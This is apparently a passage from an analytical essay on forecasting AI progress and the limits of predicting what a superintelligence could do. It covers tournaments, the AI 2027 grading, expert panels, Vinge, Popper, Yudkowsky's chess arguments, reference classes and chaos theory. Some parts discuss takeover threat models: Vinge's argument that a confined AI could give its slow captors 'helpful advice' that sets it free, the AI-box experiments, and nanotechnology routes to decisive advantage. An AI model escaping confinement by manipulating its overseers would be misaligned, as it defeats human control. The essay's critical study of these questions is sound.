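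Dividing the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' gives a rough measure of how strongly the results favour the experts. For the olympiad result, the ratio is 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this assumes the four tests were independent. All four outcomes resulted from general improvement in language models, so a group that misjudged that improvement would probably have been wrong on every question. A fair figure is therefore closer to the ratio for a single question, which is between 2 and 4.

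Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts had expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were closer to the results for AI but further off for climate technology.

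Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual participants did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, for which such simple assumptions work well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. There was weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than assuming no change, but they were no more accurate than assuming the trend would continue.

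### Accurate forecasters disagreed about the long run

The organisers also checked whether participants' short-run accuracy was correlated with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

In the tournament, people's accuracy was almost unrelated to their beliefs about the long run. For arguments about superintelligence, this matters more than the forecasters' errors about AI progress. No one can yet score a forecast of what a superintelligence could do, so people may adopt the views of whoever has been right about smaller questions. A sceptic might side with the superforecasters because of their long record of accuracy, while someone more worried might side with the experts because they came closer on AI, but the tournament gives little support for either choice.

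In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Months of debate in the original tournament had not brought the two camps closer. In the later project, participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk. This approach is more promising than comparing general records of accuracy.

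Forecasting skill may still help with long-range questions despite the near-zero correlation. Thirty-eight questions give a noisy measure of skill, especially when many of them were easy, and noise hides real correlations. The overall scores also combined AI with bioweapons and energy, so a participant who understood AI unusually well could have lost that advantage on the other topics. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

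### Forecasts made in 2025

The AI Digest, a publication that explains AI, asked people around the start of 2025 to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, helped analyse the 421 entries. Most respondents found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, and were not typical of the public. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

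| Question | Value given at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; a score of 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
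| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These respondents did much better on benchmarks than the tournament's participants had, although they were forecasting one year ahead instead of about three. Their near-perfect median for FrontierMath was partly luck, because early and late forecasts missed in opposite directions. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median of those made after it was about 10% too high.

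Some of the errors had little to do with judging AI's abilities. On Cybench, several respondents guessed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. On revenue, the starting figure was already out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that a better one would have raised a typical forecast to only about $19 billion. Even people who expected AI to transform the world did not foresee that revenue would grow almost fivefold in a year.

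Respondents could also give ranges that they were 80% sure were right. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the answer, far better than the 30 to 40% in the studies that Muehlhauser cited. For revenue, 58% did. Fewer than half of the respondents gave ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones. People who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmarks as people who expected it later. In the tournament, too, the camps were about equally accurate.

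### AI 2027

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), later checked its numerical predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared how fast each quantity had moved with the pace in the scenario, and estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. In July 2026 they added a note that newer data pointed to about 75%.

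In the scenario, for example, an AI company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value around October, six months after publication, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the scenario's 85%. But OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.

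The authors got 65% by averaging within categories first. A simple average of all the individual predictions would have given 75%, and the median 84%. They also scored their own work, though they chose the less flattering method and published the full list.

By August 2026 the scenario looked more accurate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario had described. In November, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up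 that large by November had been below 4%. They now think AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

Kokotajlo's own forecasts have moved quickly. At the start of 2026, his median date for when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. New evidence can justify such changes, but a shift of about two years in eight months shows that the forecasts were imprecise.

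METR's figure is uncertain too, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of the sudden revisions are overdue, because the companies had already been describing how fast they were moving.

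### The expert panel and Todd's comparison

Since the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the early forecasts predicted far less progress than the heads of AI companies who were warning of imminent superintelligence.

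In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best AI score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems. Earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to those AI could already solve.

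Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared a wider set of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026. According to Todd (2026), superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, a sensible reader would have expected it in six to 18 months.

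The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The panel's median expert later gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or help substantially, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had also forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but AI reached 40% a year before that and 94% by September 2026.

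Todd blames two mistakes for his own misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. If the number of problems a model can solve doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a test can look almost impossible shortly before AI masters it. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both.

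Most forecasters in Todd's comparison, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and he reports that there has been none. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. The comparison covers only about 18 months of unusually fast progress. Company leaders have commercial reasons to promise a lot, and the same promises would have looked much less accurate in a slower period.

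In April and May 2026 the panel rated how important AI will be by 2040, as it had in its first survey. The scale, devised by Nate Silver, puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The gap between the two groups shrank by just over half, while the public's answers hardly changed.

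Those changes are modest, given how badly the benchmark forecasts had missed. Even the new forecasts soon looked as if they might be too low. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would be able to complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled person 3 hours and 24 minutes. Before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

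The panel expects AGI much later than Lifland and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*. The panel's question set a demanding standard: a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, expected this in about 2050. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The panel answered six months before METR published its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty years.

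### From test scores to laboratories and conversations

Most of the AI results that forecasters underestimated were scores on tests with checkable answers, or the revenue of the companies whose models did well on them. These underestimates are good evidence that AI is improving faster than most informed people expect, which weakens any argument that superintelligence is too remote to worry about. They are much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could build, because the speed of AI progress does not determine what is chemically possible or how long an experiment takes.

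Forecasters expected too much of hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines, which are physical technologies. These are only two examples, and no superintelligence was working on either. But someone who argues that experts underestimated AI, and so must be underestimating nanotechnology, needs to explain why building nanotechnology is more like sitting a mathematics exam than building a carbon-capture plant. Alexander warned against this kind of correction, in which people admit that forecasts could be wrong in either direction but adjust them only in the direction they already favoured. Extrapolating a trend doesn't help either, because nobody has a series of measurements of self-copying molecular machines.

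The expert panel expects the physical world to change fairly slowly even if AI advances quickly. In one of the panel's scenarios, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100, compared with 85 if AI progress is slow and 79 in 2023. In the same scenario, tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria still kill 500,000 people in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that many panellists doubted new treatments would be decisive, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high.

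The experts take the risks of rapid progress seriously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 10% chance in the fast scenario, and 2% in the slow one, that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts may be underestimating AI's benefits or dangers again, but nobody can score forecasts for 2050 or 2100 yet.

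Two questions in the AI Digest survey, both about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models were, came closer to the abilities in dispute. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Many had reasoned that models would not invent new threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right, but says they overlooked how much a model could help a person with only basic training. This is some evidence that forecasters also underestimate AI's usefulness in a laboratory, although helping a beginner with existing science is a much smaller feat than inventing a new form of manufacturing. Respondents also gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its persuasion rating from medium to high, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks in April 2025, so that forecast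 could not be checked.

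## Can people predict what a far more intelligent mind could do?

The forecasters who underestimated AI were at least predicting things that people could later measure. Some writers think superintelligence is harder to forecast, because foreseeing its inventions seems to take intelligence that the forecaster lacks. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known arguments that such predictions must fail.

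### Vinge's "opaque wall"

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, told a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) calls the arrival of that intelligence the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers were the first to find it hard to imagine what lay beyond that point. They had once set their wildest stories millions of years ahead, but now met "an opaque wall across the future" only decades away.

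Vinge's reason was an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, because the world itself has to test each variation. People can test ideas in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations even faster would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. He also expected superhuman minds to differ from human ones in a deeper way than speed, just as a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years of dog time would probably never arrive at a human insight.

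The analogy is a fair reason to expect surprises, but it does not show that nothing can be predicted, and Vinge himself made plenty of predictions. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. He also argued that nobody could keep such a mind confined. He compared its position to being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your own time, he argued, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. Vinge could make this argument without saying what the advice would be.

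In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea, and 13 did (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Several of them objected to the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Hanson himself argued that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp a higher mind in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge replied with a milder version of his claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He admitted that he had no decisive answer to Hanson, though his intuition still favoured the stronger version.

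Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, had little objection to the milder wording. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that the world of our descendants a billion years from now is very hard to picture. But Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman AI, and Hanson wanted an argument for why it would happen so quickly.

The programmer Hal Finney argued that people might be able to predict some simple things about minds they could not understand. He was replying, in an email discussion collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), to the common claim that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to insects. Finney pointed out that insects predict people rather well in the few respects that matter to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive by living with us.

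But the insects' success depended on instincts selected over millions of years of living among large animals. The dodo had no such history, and it did not flee from the sailors who landed on Mauritius in 1598. It was extinct within about a century. People would also meet the first superintelligence without experience of one, but unlike the dodo, they can reason about it beforehand, which is the ability Hanson was relying on.

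### Popper's argument from future knowledge

Popper's target was historicism, his name for theories, such as Marx's, that claim to have found the laws by which history unfolds. He published the argument in 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Its core, as *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets it out, has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
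2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, as a critical article on Mises Wire points out. Popper's reason for step 2 was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If we could predict a piece of future knowledge, we would already have it, so it would not be future knowledge. For example, anyone who could have explained in 1957 exactly how the internet would work would have invented it then.

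This argument is convincing about the content of a discovery, but much less so about whether the discovery will happen or what people will be able to do with it. In 1945 Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio signals through satellites that stay above one point on the equator, almost twenty years before anyone put one there. He didn't know what electronics they would use, and he imagined space stations with people on board, but he was right about their orbit and their purpose. More recently, many forecasters didn't need to have the proof of a Millennium Prize problem to give AI some chance of solving one.

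Popper said his argument still allowed predictions that certain developments would take place under certain conditions. Step 3 is therefore too strong if it covers every statement about the future, although it may still hold against the grand theories he was attacking.

Popper's argument implies that nobody can write down the best machine a superintelligence would design. But people can investigate now whether a machine with given abilities could exist. The argument also counts against confident detail on either side of the debate. A scenario that specifies the superintelligence's methods step by step is probably wrong about the steps, and an objection that assumes it would use today's methods is probably wrong too.

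### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky starts from nearly the same observation as Popper but draws a more hopeful conclusion. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), he imagines playing chess against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. If he could predict each of Kasparov's moves, he could play at least as well by making those moves himself. Since he is the weaker player, he cannot predict the moves, but he can still predict that Kasparov will win.

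This adds something to "the moves will be surprising", as Yudkowsky shows with an imaginary opponent who is as unpredictable as Kasparov but has none of his skill. For every position, Yudkowsky writes down how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each legal move, and a computer picks a move at random using those probabilities. Before each turn, Yudkowsky is exactly as unsure of the computer's move as he would be of Kasparov's. But he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. If the computer makes a move he thought very unlikely, it has probably blundered, whereas such a move from Kasparov probably means that Yudkowsky has missed something.

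The rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess puts numbers on this. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. With a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a gap of 800 points, it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

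| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

An expected score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred chess games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. The formula does not include openings, sacrifices or style, so a spectator who does not know how the pieces move could use it to bet sensibly on the result.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky explains why we can predict the outcome of an intelligent agent's actions without predicting the actions themselves. In his example, a friend is driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't say which way the car will turn at any junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport because his friend knows the city, can plan a route and wants him to catch the flight. He would have made the same prediction if they had started from another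 part of town and taken different turns.

One commenter thought this was unremarkable. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are inside. The temperature is easy to predict because the thermostat switches the heating on and off to keep it steady. The commenter added that we expect Kasparov to win because he has a record of beating ordinary masters.

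The lack of a record is a serious difficulty for arguments about superintelligence. An Elo rating summarises games already played, and a superintelligence has no comparable record. People disagree about how much its skill would achieve in a laboratory or a conversation. Advocates of these arguments can say that a superintelligence excels at nearly all intellectual tasks by definition, so nobody needs a record to establish its skill, but the definition does not specify what that skill would achieve.

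The chess analogy also assumes that the rules are fixed, that the player's goal is known and that skill decides the result.

Chess players know every legal move. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock over the board. Nobody has a complete list of the moves possible in the physical world. A superintelligence might therefore find options that people never thought of, but some of the moves that people imagine for it may turn out to be impossible.

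The outcome depends just as much on the goal as on the skill. If the friend in the car were secretly a kidnapper, the same driving skill would take the passenger somewhere else. No one knows what a future superintelligence would want, so we can predict little from the claim that "it will get what it wants" without a further argument about its aims.

Skill decides chess, but it matters less in many other contests. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a careful child, and a genius does no better at roulette than anyone else. In many practical problems, small uncertainties grow until no one can predict the result, which limits how much planning can achieve.

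Skill also doesn't always make up for a lack of resources. By a common rule of thumb in chess, a pawn is worth roughly 200 rating points and a queen about nine pawns. By that arithmetic, a program rated 3,500 that started without its queen would play like someone rated 1,700, and a grandmaster rated 2,500 would score about 0.99 points per game against it.

Enthusiasts have since tried this kind of match. The *'AI chess' directory* lists reports from 2025 on versions of the program Leela that start without a queen or another piece. In fast games without its queen, Leela beats many players rated well above 1,700. The rule of thumb seems to fail when a program has learned to exploit the mistakes of weaker opponents. A large enough head start beats superior skill, but people can misjudge how large it has to be.

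Even if all three assumptions held, the chess analogy would support only the general claim that the superintelligence would win. Building nanotechnology and talking someone into submission are particular ways of winning, like a queen sacrifice in chess. By Yudkowsky's own reasoning, nobody should be confident that a stronger player will choose either one, and he offers the nanotechnology scenario only as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

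### What a lower bound can establish

The simplest lower-bound argument has two premises. The first is that somebody or something has already done X under certain conditions. The second is that a superintelligence would have at least the same abilities and would work under conditions at least as good. It follows that a superintelligence could do X. This answers the objection that "nobody can know", because accepting the argument doesn't require understanding how a superintelligence thinks. Similarly, a person who has never met a grandmaster can be sure that a grandmaster can do whatever a good club player can do at chess.

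In Yudkowsky's quiz dialogue, the host asks how small a solar-powered factory could be and still build a complete copy of itself from raw materials, and how long the copying would take. Soberskeptic guesses ten metres on a side and about a week, and adds that a real one would break whenever it rained. Oldhand says it would be less than a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) across and take less than an hour. The host points out that a tree is a solar-powered factory that copies itself, mostly out of air and water. Small algae do the same and are not much more than a micron across. Their cells contain ribosomes, molecular machines that can assemble practically any protein given the right instructions.

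*Prochlorococcus*, a bacterium that lives on sunlight in the open ocean, is about 0.6 microns across, which meets the size limit. If living cells count as machinery, this refutes Soberskeptic's claim that machinery cannot be that small. It does not fully establish Oldhand's answer, because *Prochlorococcus* divides only about once a day, and even the fastest sunlight-powered cells known take more than an hour. Oldhand's figure for speed is extrapolated from theoretical designs for machines that nobody has built, so it is only as reliable as those designs.

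The second premise is also easy to overlook. Evolution produced algae, but it took billions of years and an ocean full of microbes. Algae show that physics permits tiny solar-powered things that copy themselves, but not that a designer could invent a new one in a month or build it from tougher materials than living cells. Whether tougher materials would work depends on chemistry. A natural example usually settles only the first of the five questions that "could" combines.

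Most of the quiz's other examples come from computer security, where human researchers have stolen secrets and sent signals by routes that most people would have called impossible.

Yudkowsky chose all these examples after a person or some other living thing had already succeeded at them. Suppose that people propose a hundred astonishing feats and fifteen turn out to be possible. Contestants quizzed only on those fifteen would learn to answer "yes" every time and would score 100%. If they then answered "yes" to all hundred proposals, they would be right about fifteen. The quiz can't show what proportion of proposed feats are possible, because it leaves out those that clever people tried and failed to achieve.

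One surprising success also doesn't show that a different one is possible. A trick that works on a memory chip shows that chips have unexpected weaknesses, but it is relevant to the brain only if brains have similar weaknesses, which needs its own evidence. The last question in Yudkowsky's quiz is about what a superintelligence could do to a person by talking. There he moves from feats that people have demonstrated to an argument about how insecure human minds must be. He finishes with his own experiments, in which he played a confined AI and tried to talk another person into letting it out, but most of that discussion is not a lower-bound argument.

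Near the end, Oldhand says he wants to break the habit of deciding that something is impossible because it sounds hard and no method comes to mind. The examples do serve that limited purpose, since a few counterexamples are enough to discredit the habit. But they don't show how often something that sounds impossible really is impossible.

### The faster-than-light question

Oldhand gives one firm "no" in the quiz, saying that even a superintelligence could not cross astronomical distances much faster than light. One of his two reasons is that physics appears to forbid it. According to the theory of relativity, a signal faster than light would, for some observers, arrive before it was sent, and experiments have supported relativity for more than a century.

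His other reason is that we see no sign of alien civilisations in the sky. He argues that if anyone in the universe could travel that fast, some civilisation would by now have filled the sky with its works. The quiz host adds that the Sun formed early compared with most of the stars that could ever support life. We should expect this if civilisations eventually spread everywhere and leave no room for newcomers, because a species like ours could then appear only early on. If travel were much faster, the room would have run out sooner, and we should expect to find ourselves around an even earlier star.

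Readers of the dialogue disputed this inference on several grounds:

- If life is extremely rare, the sky could be empty even though fast travel is possible. Yudkowsky's answer is that we should then find ourselves in an older universe. The reply was that rare life and fast travel push the expected date in opposite directions, so the age of the universe cannot settle both at once.
- A drive might work between stars but not between galaxies, in which case distant civilisations could not have reached us.
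- The Sun counts as early only if red dwarfs, small stars that burn for trillions of years, can support complex life. There are good reasons to doubt that they can.
- The argument treats us as a random sample from all the species that will ever exist, and philosophers disagree about whether that is legitimate.

These objections considerably weaken the astronomical argument but do not affect the physics. Oldhand's "no" is therefore still the best answer, and it shows that someone can believe in powerful superintelligence without believing that its powers would be unlimited.

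### Which past cases count

When physical law does not settle a question, forecasters usually rely on a reference class, a set of similar cases. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected many reference classes for the danger from superhuman AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, he defends the method by arguing that starting from base rates has worked in fields where people can check the results. He argues that forecasters should expect the method to feel wrong, because it usually does.

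His classes give different answers. One class covers how often a species dies out when a much more capable one appears, and the figures range from zero to 67%, depending on which species he counts. Another covers asteroids, supernovae, biological weapons and other proposed causes of human extinction, and the highest figure over fifty years is 0.056%. Taking all his classes together, he estimates the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He estimates that AI would come to control between 5% and 60% of humanity's resources. These are estimates of harm and control, not of technical ability, but the choice of class would also affect any estimate of what a superintelligence could build.

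Freitas-Groff's estimate of the chance that the next threatening invention will cause human extinction depends heavily on how earlier ones are counted. No invention has yet caused human extinction, but that does not prove the risk is zero, so he uses a standard statistical correction that puts the chance at 0.5/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of threatening inventions so far. If history contains 7, the estimate is 6.25%. If it contains 80, the estimate is about 0.6%. His own results run from 0.61% to 6.33%. Counting "explosives" as one invention or as a dozen can therefore change the estimate severalfold.

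Critics call this kind of exchange "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the class that suits it and the argument makes no progress. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but does not think it defeats the method. He says that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows what a person has to believe to reach a high or low number. In his results, the people with most reason to worry are those who think AI resembles a new species. He also recommends starting from a base rate and then adjusting it for the arguments, rather than treating it as final.

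Some opponents of the method reject every class on the list. They say a reliable forecast needs either truly similar cases or a model of how the thing works, and that nothing in history resembles a mind far beyond the human range, since earlier technologies did not make plans and earlier species did not write software. On this view, even a carefully calculated average over past inventions measures the wrong thing.

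Superintelligence as a whole may well have no good reference class. That would remove one reason to think its supposed powers are unlikely, but it would not be a reason to think they are likely. Anyone who sets base rates aside has to rely on a model, and a model that nobody can test against past cases deserves less confidence.

Dividing the question makes the dispute more manageable. Whether a superintelligence would quickly build nanotechnology depends partly on the mind itself, which has no precedent, and partly on laboratories, suppliers and chemical reactions, where there are many precedents. Base rates can inform the second part even if they are useless for the first.

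### What follows from ignorance

Deciding that nobody can know provides little information, as Yudkowsky's chess essay shows, though it may appeal to people who find neither base rates nor models convincing. If Kasparov has 37 legal moves, an observer who knows nothing about chess can give each a probability of 1 in 37. Kasparov will play exactly one of them, so the observer is perfectly calibrated, but no more useful than the forecaster who says "30%" every morning.

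In chess, the rules determine the list of 37 moves, but for superintelligence people have to make up the list of possibilities themselves, and the probabilities they reach depend on that list. Suppose they want to know whether a superintelligence could build self-copying machines within a year. If they list only "yes" and "no" and treat them as equally likely, "yes" gets a probability of 50%. If they list five equally likely possibilities (within a year, within ten years, within a hundred, later, or never), "within a year" gets 20%. Someone who knows nothing about the question has no reason to prefer either list.

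Ignorance of what a far more intelligent mind could do cannot justify a probability of either 1% or 99%. A sceptic needs a base rate or a specific obstacle to support the lower number. Someone who wants the higher number also needs evidence, such as a design that experts have examined and found sound, because our inability to imagine what such a mind would think of doesn't show that a workable method exists.

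The less we know about a superintelligence's methods, the harder it is to justify predicting that it would use a particular one. More general predictions are less affected. The claim that it would find some way to gain a decisive advantage could come true by many routes, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas the claim that it would do so by building nanotechnology within a year, unnoticed, could come true by only one.

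Few people are completely ignorant of what a superintelligence could do, even though nobody can say what it would think of. Chemists, for example, know a good deal about how molecules react, and a superintelligence would have to work with the same molecules.

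## How far ahead could any intelligence predict the world?

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it. If it could also analyse all that information, he wrote, it would see the future as clearly as the past. Chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences grow exponentially, shows why no real mind could come close to this, however well it reasoned.

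### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, worked through the example of a simplified pinball machine. Three discs of radius *R* stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with a gap of *L* between each pair. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The player launches the ball once, aiming to keep it bouncing between the discs for as long as possible.

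Suppose the ball approaches a disc along a line that passes a distance *b* from the disc's centre. The angle θ at which it meets the surface, measured from head-on, satisfies

b = R sin θ

Now imagine a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance *db* to one side. It meets the disc at a slightly different angle, and differentiating the formula gives the difference:

dθ = db / (R cos θ)

A ball leaves the disc at the same angle at which it arrived, so a difference of dθ at the surface turns the outgoing path by 2dθ. The two paths spread apart as the balls travel at least the distance *L* to the next disc, and the gap between them grows to at least 2L dθ. Since cos θ is never more than 1,

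new gap ≥ (2L / R) × old gap

Heninger uses discs with a radius (R) of 2 cm, set 5 cm (L) apart, so each bounce multiplies any error by at least 2L/R, which is 5.

Suppose the player's aim is off by 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. After 12 bounces the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to roughly 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball that should have hit the next disc in the centre could miss it. A faster computer would not help, because the geometry is easy and the missing information is where the ball started.

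In practice, the width of an atom is a sensible limit on how precisely anyone can place the ball, because heat keeps the atoms in the ball and discs jiggling. AI Impacts overstates the case when it says that quantum mechanics makes greater precision impossible even in principle. The uncertainty principle limits how exactly anyone can fix both position and speed, but it matters less for heavy objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, it would allow about 20 predictable bounces. The number is small under either limit.

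The same reasoning gives a general rule. If the starting error is ε, the largest error anyone can tolerate is Δ, and each step multiplies the error by *g*, then the number of steps anyone can predict is

N = log(Δ / ε) / log g

The horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision. In the pinball machine, each extra bounce requires a fivefold improvement in aim.

| Error at launch | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
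|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 1 micron | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) | 10.4 |
| Width of an atom | 11.9 |

Going from the first row to the last makes the launch a million times more precise and adds fewer than nine bounces.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) reports that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere predict the weather less well than historical averages for the location. Short-range forecasts have improved at a steady pace for decades. Heninger and Johnson guess that the pace has been steady because computing power has grown exponentially while each further day of forecasting has become exponentially harder.

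The averages of a chaotic system are often predictable. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A superintelligence might be much better than people at finding such patterns. In some chaotic systems, though, the averages drift unpredictably or depend on exactly how the system started.

### Skills with low ceilings

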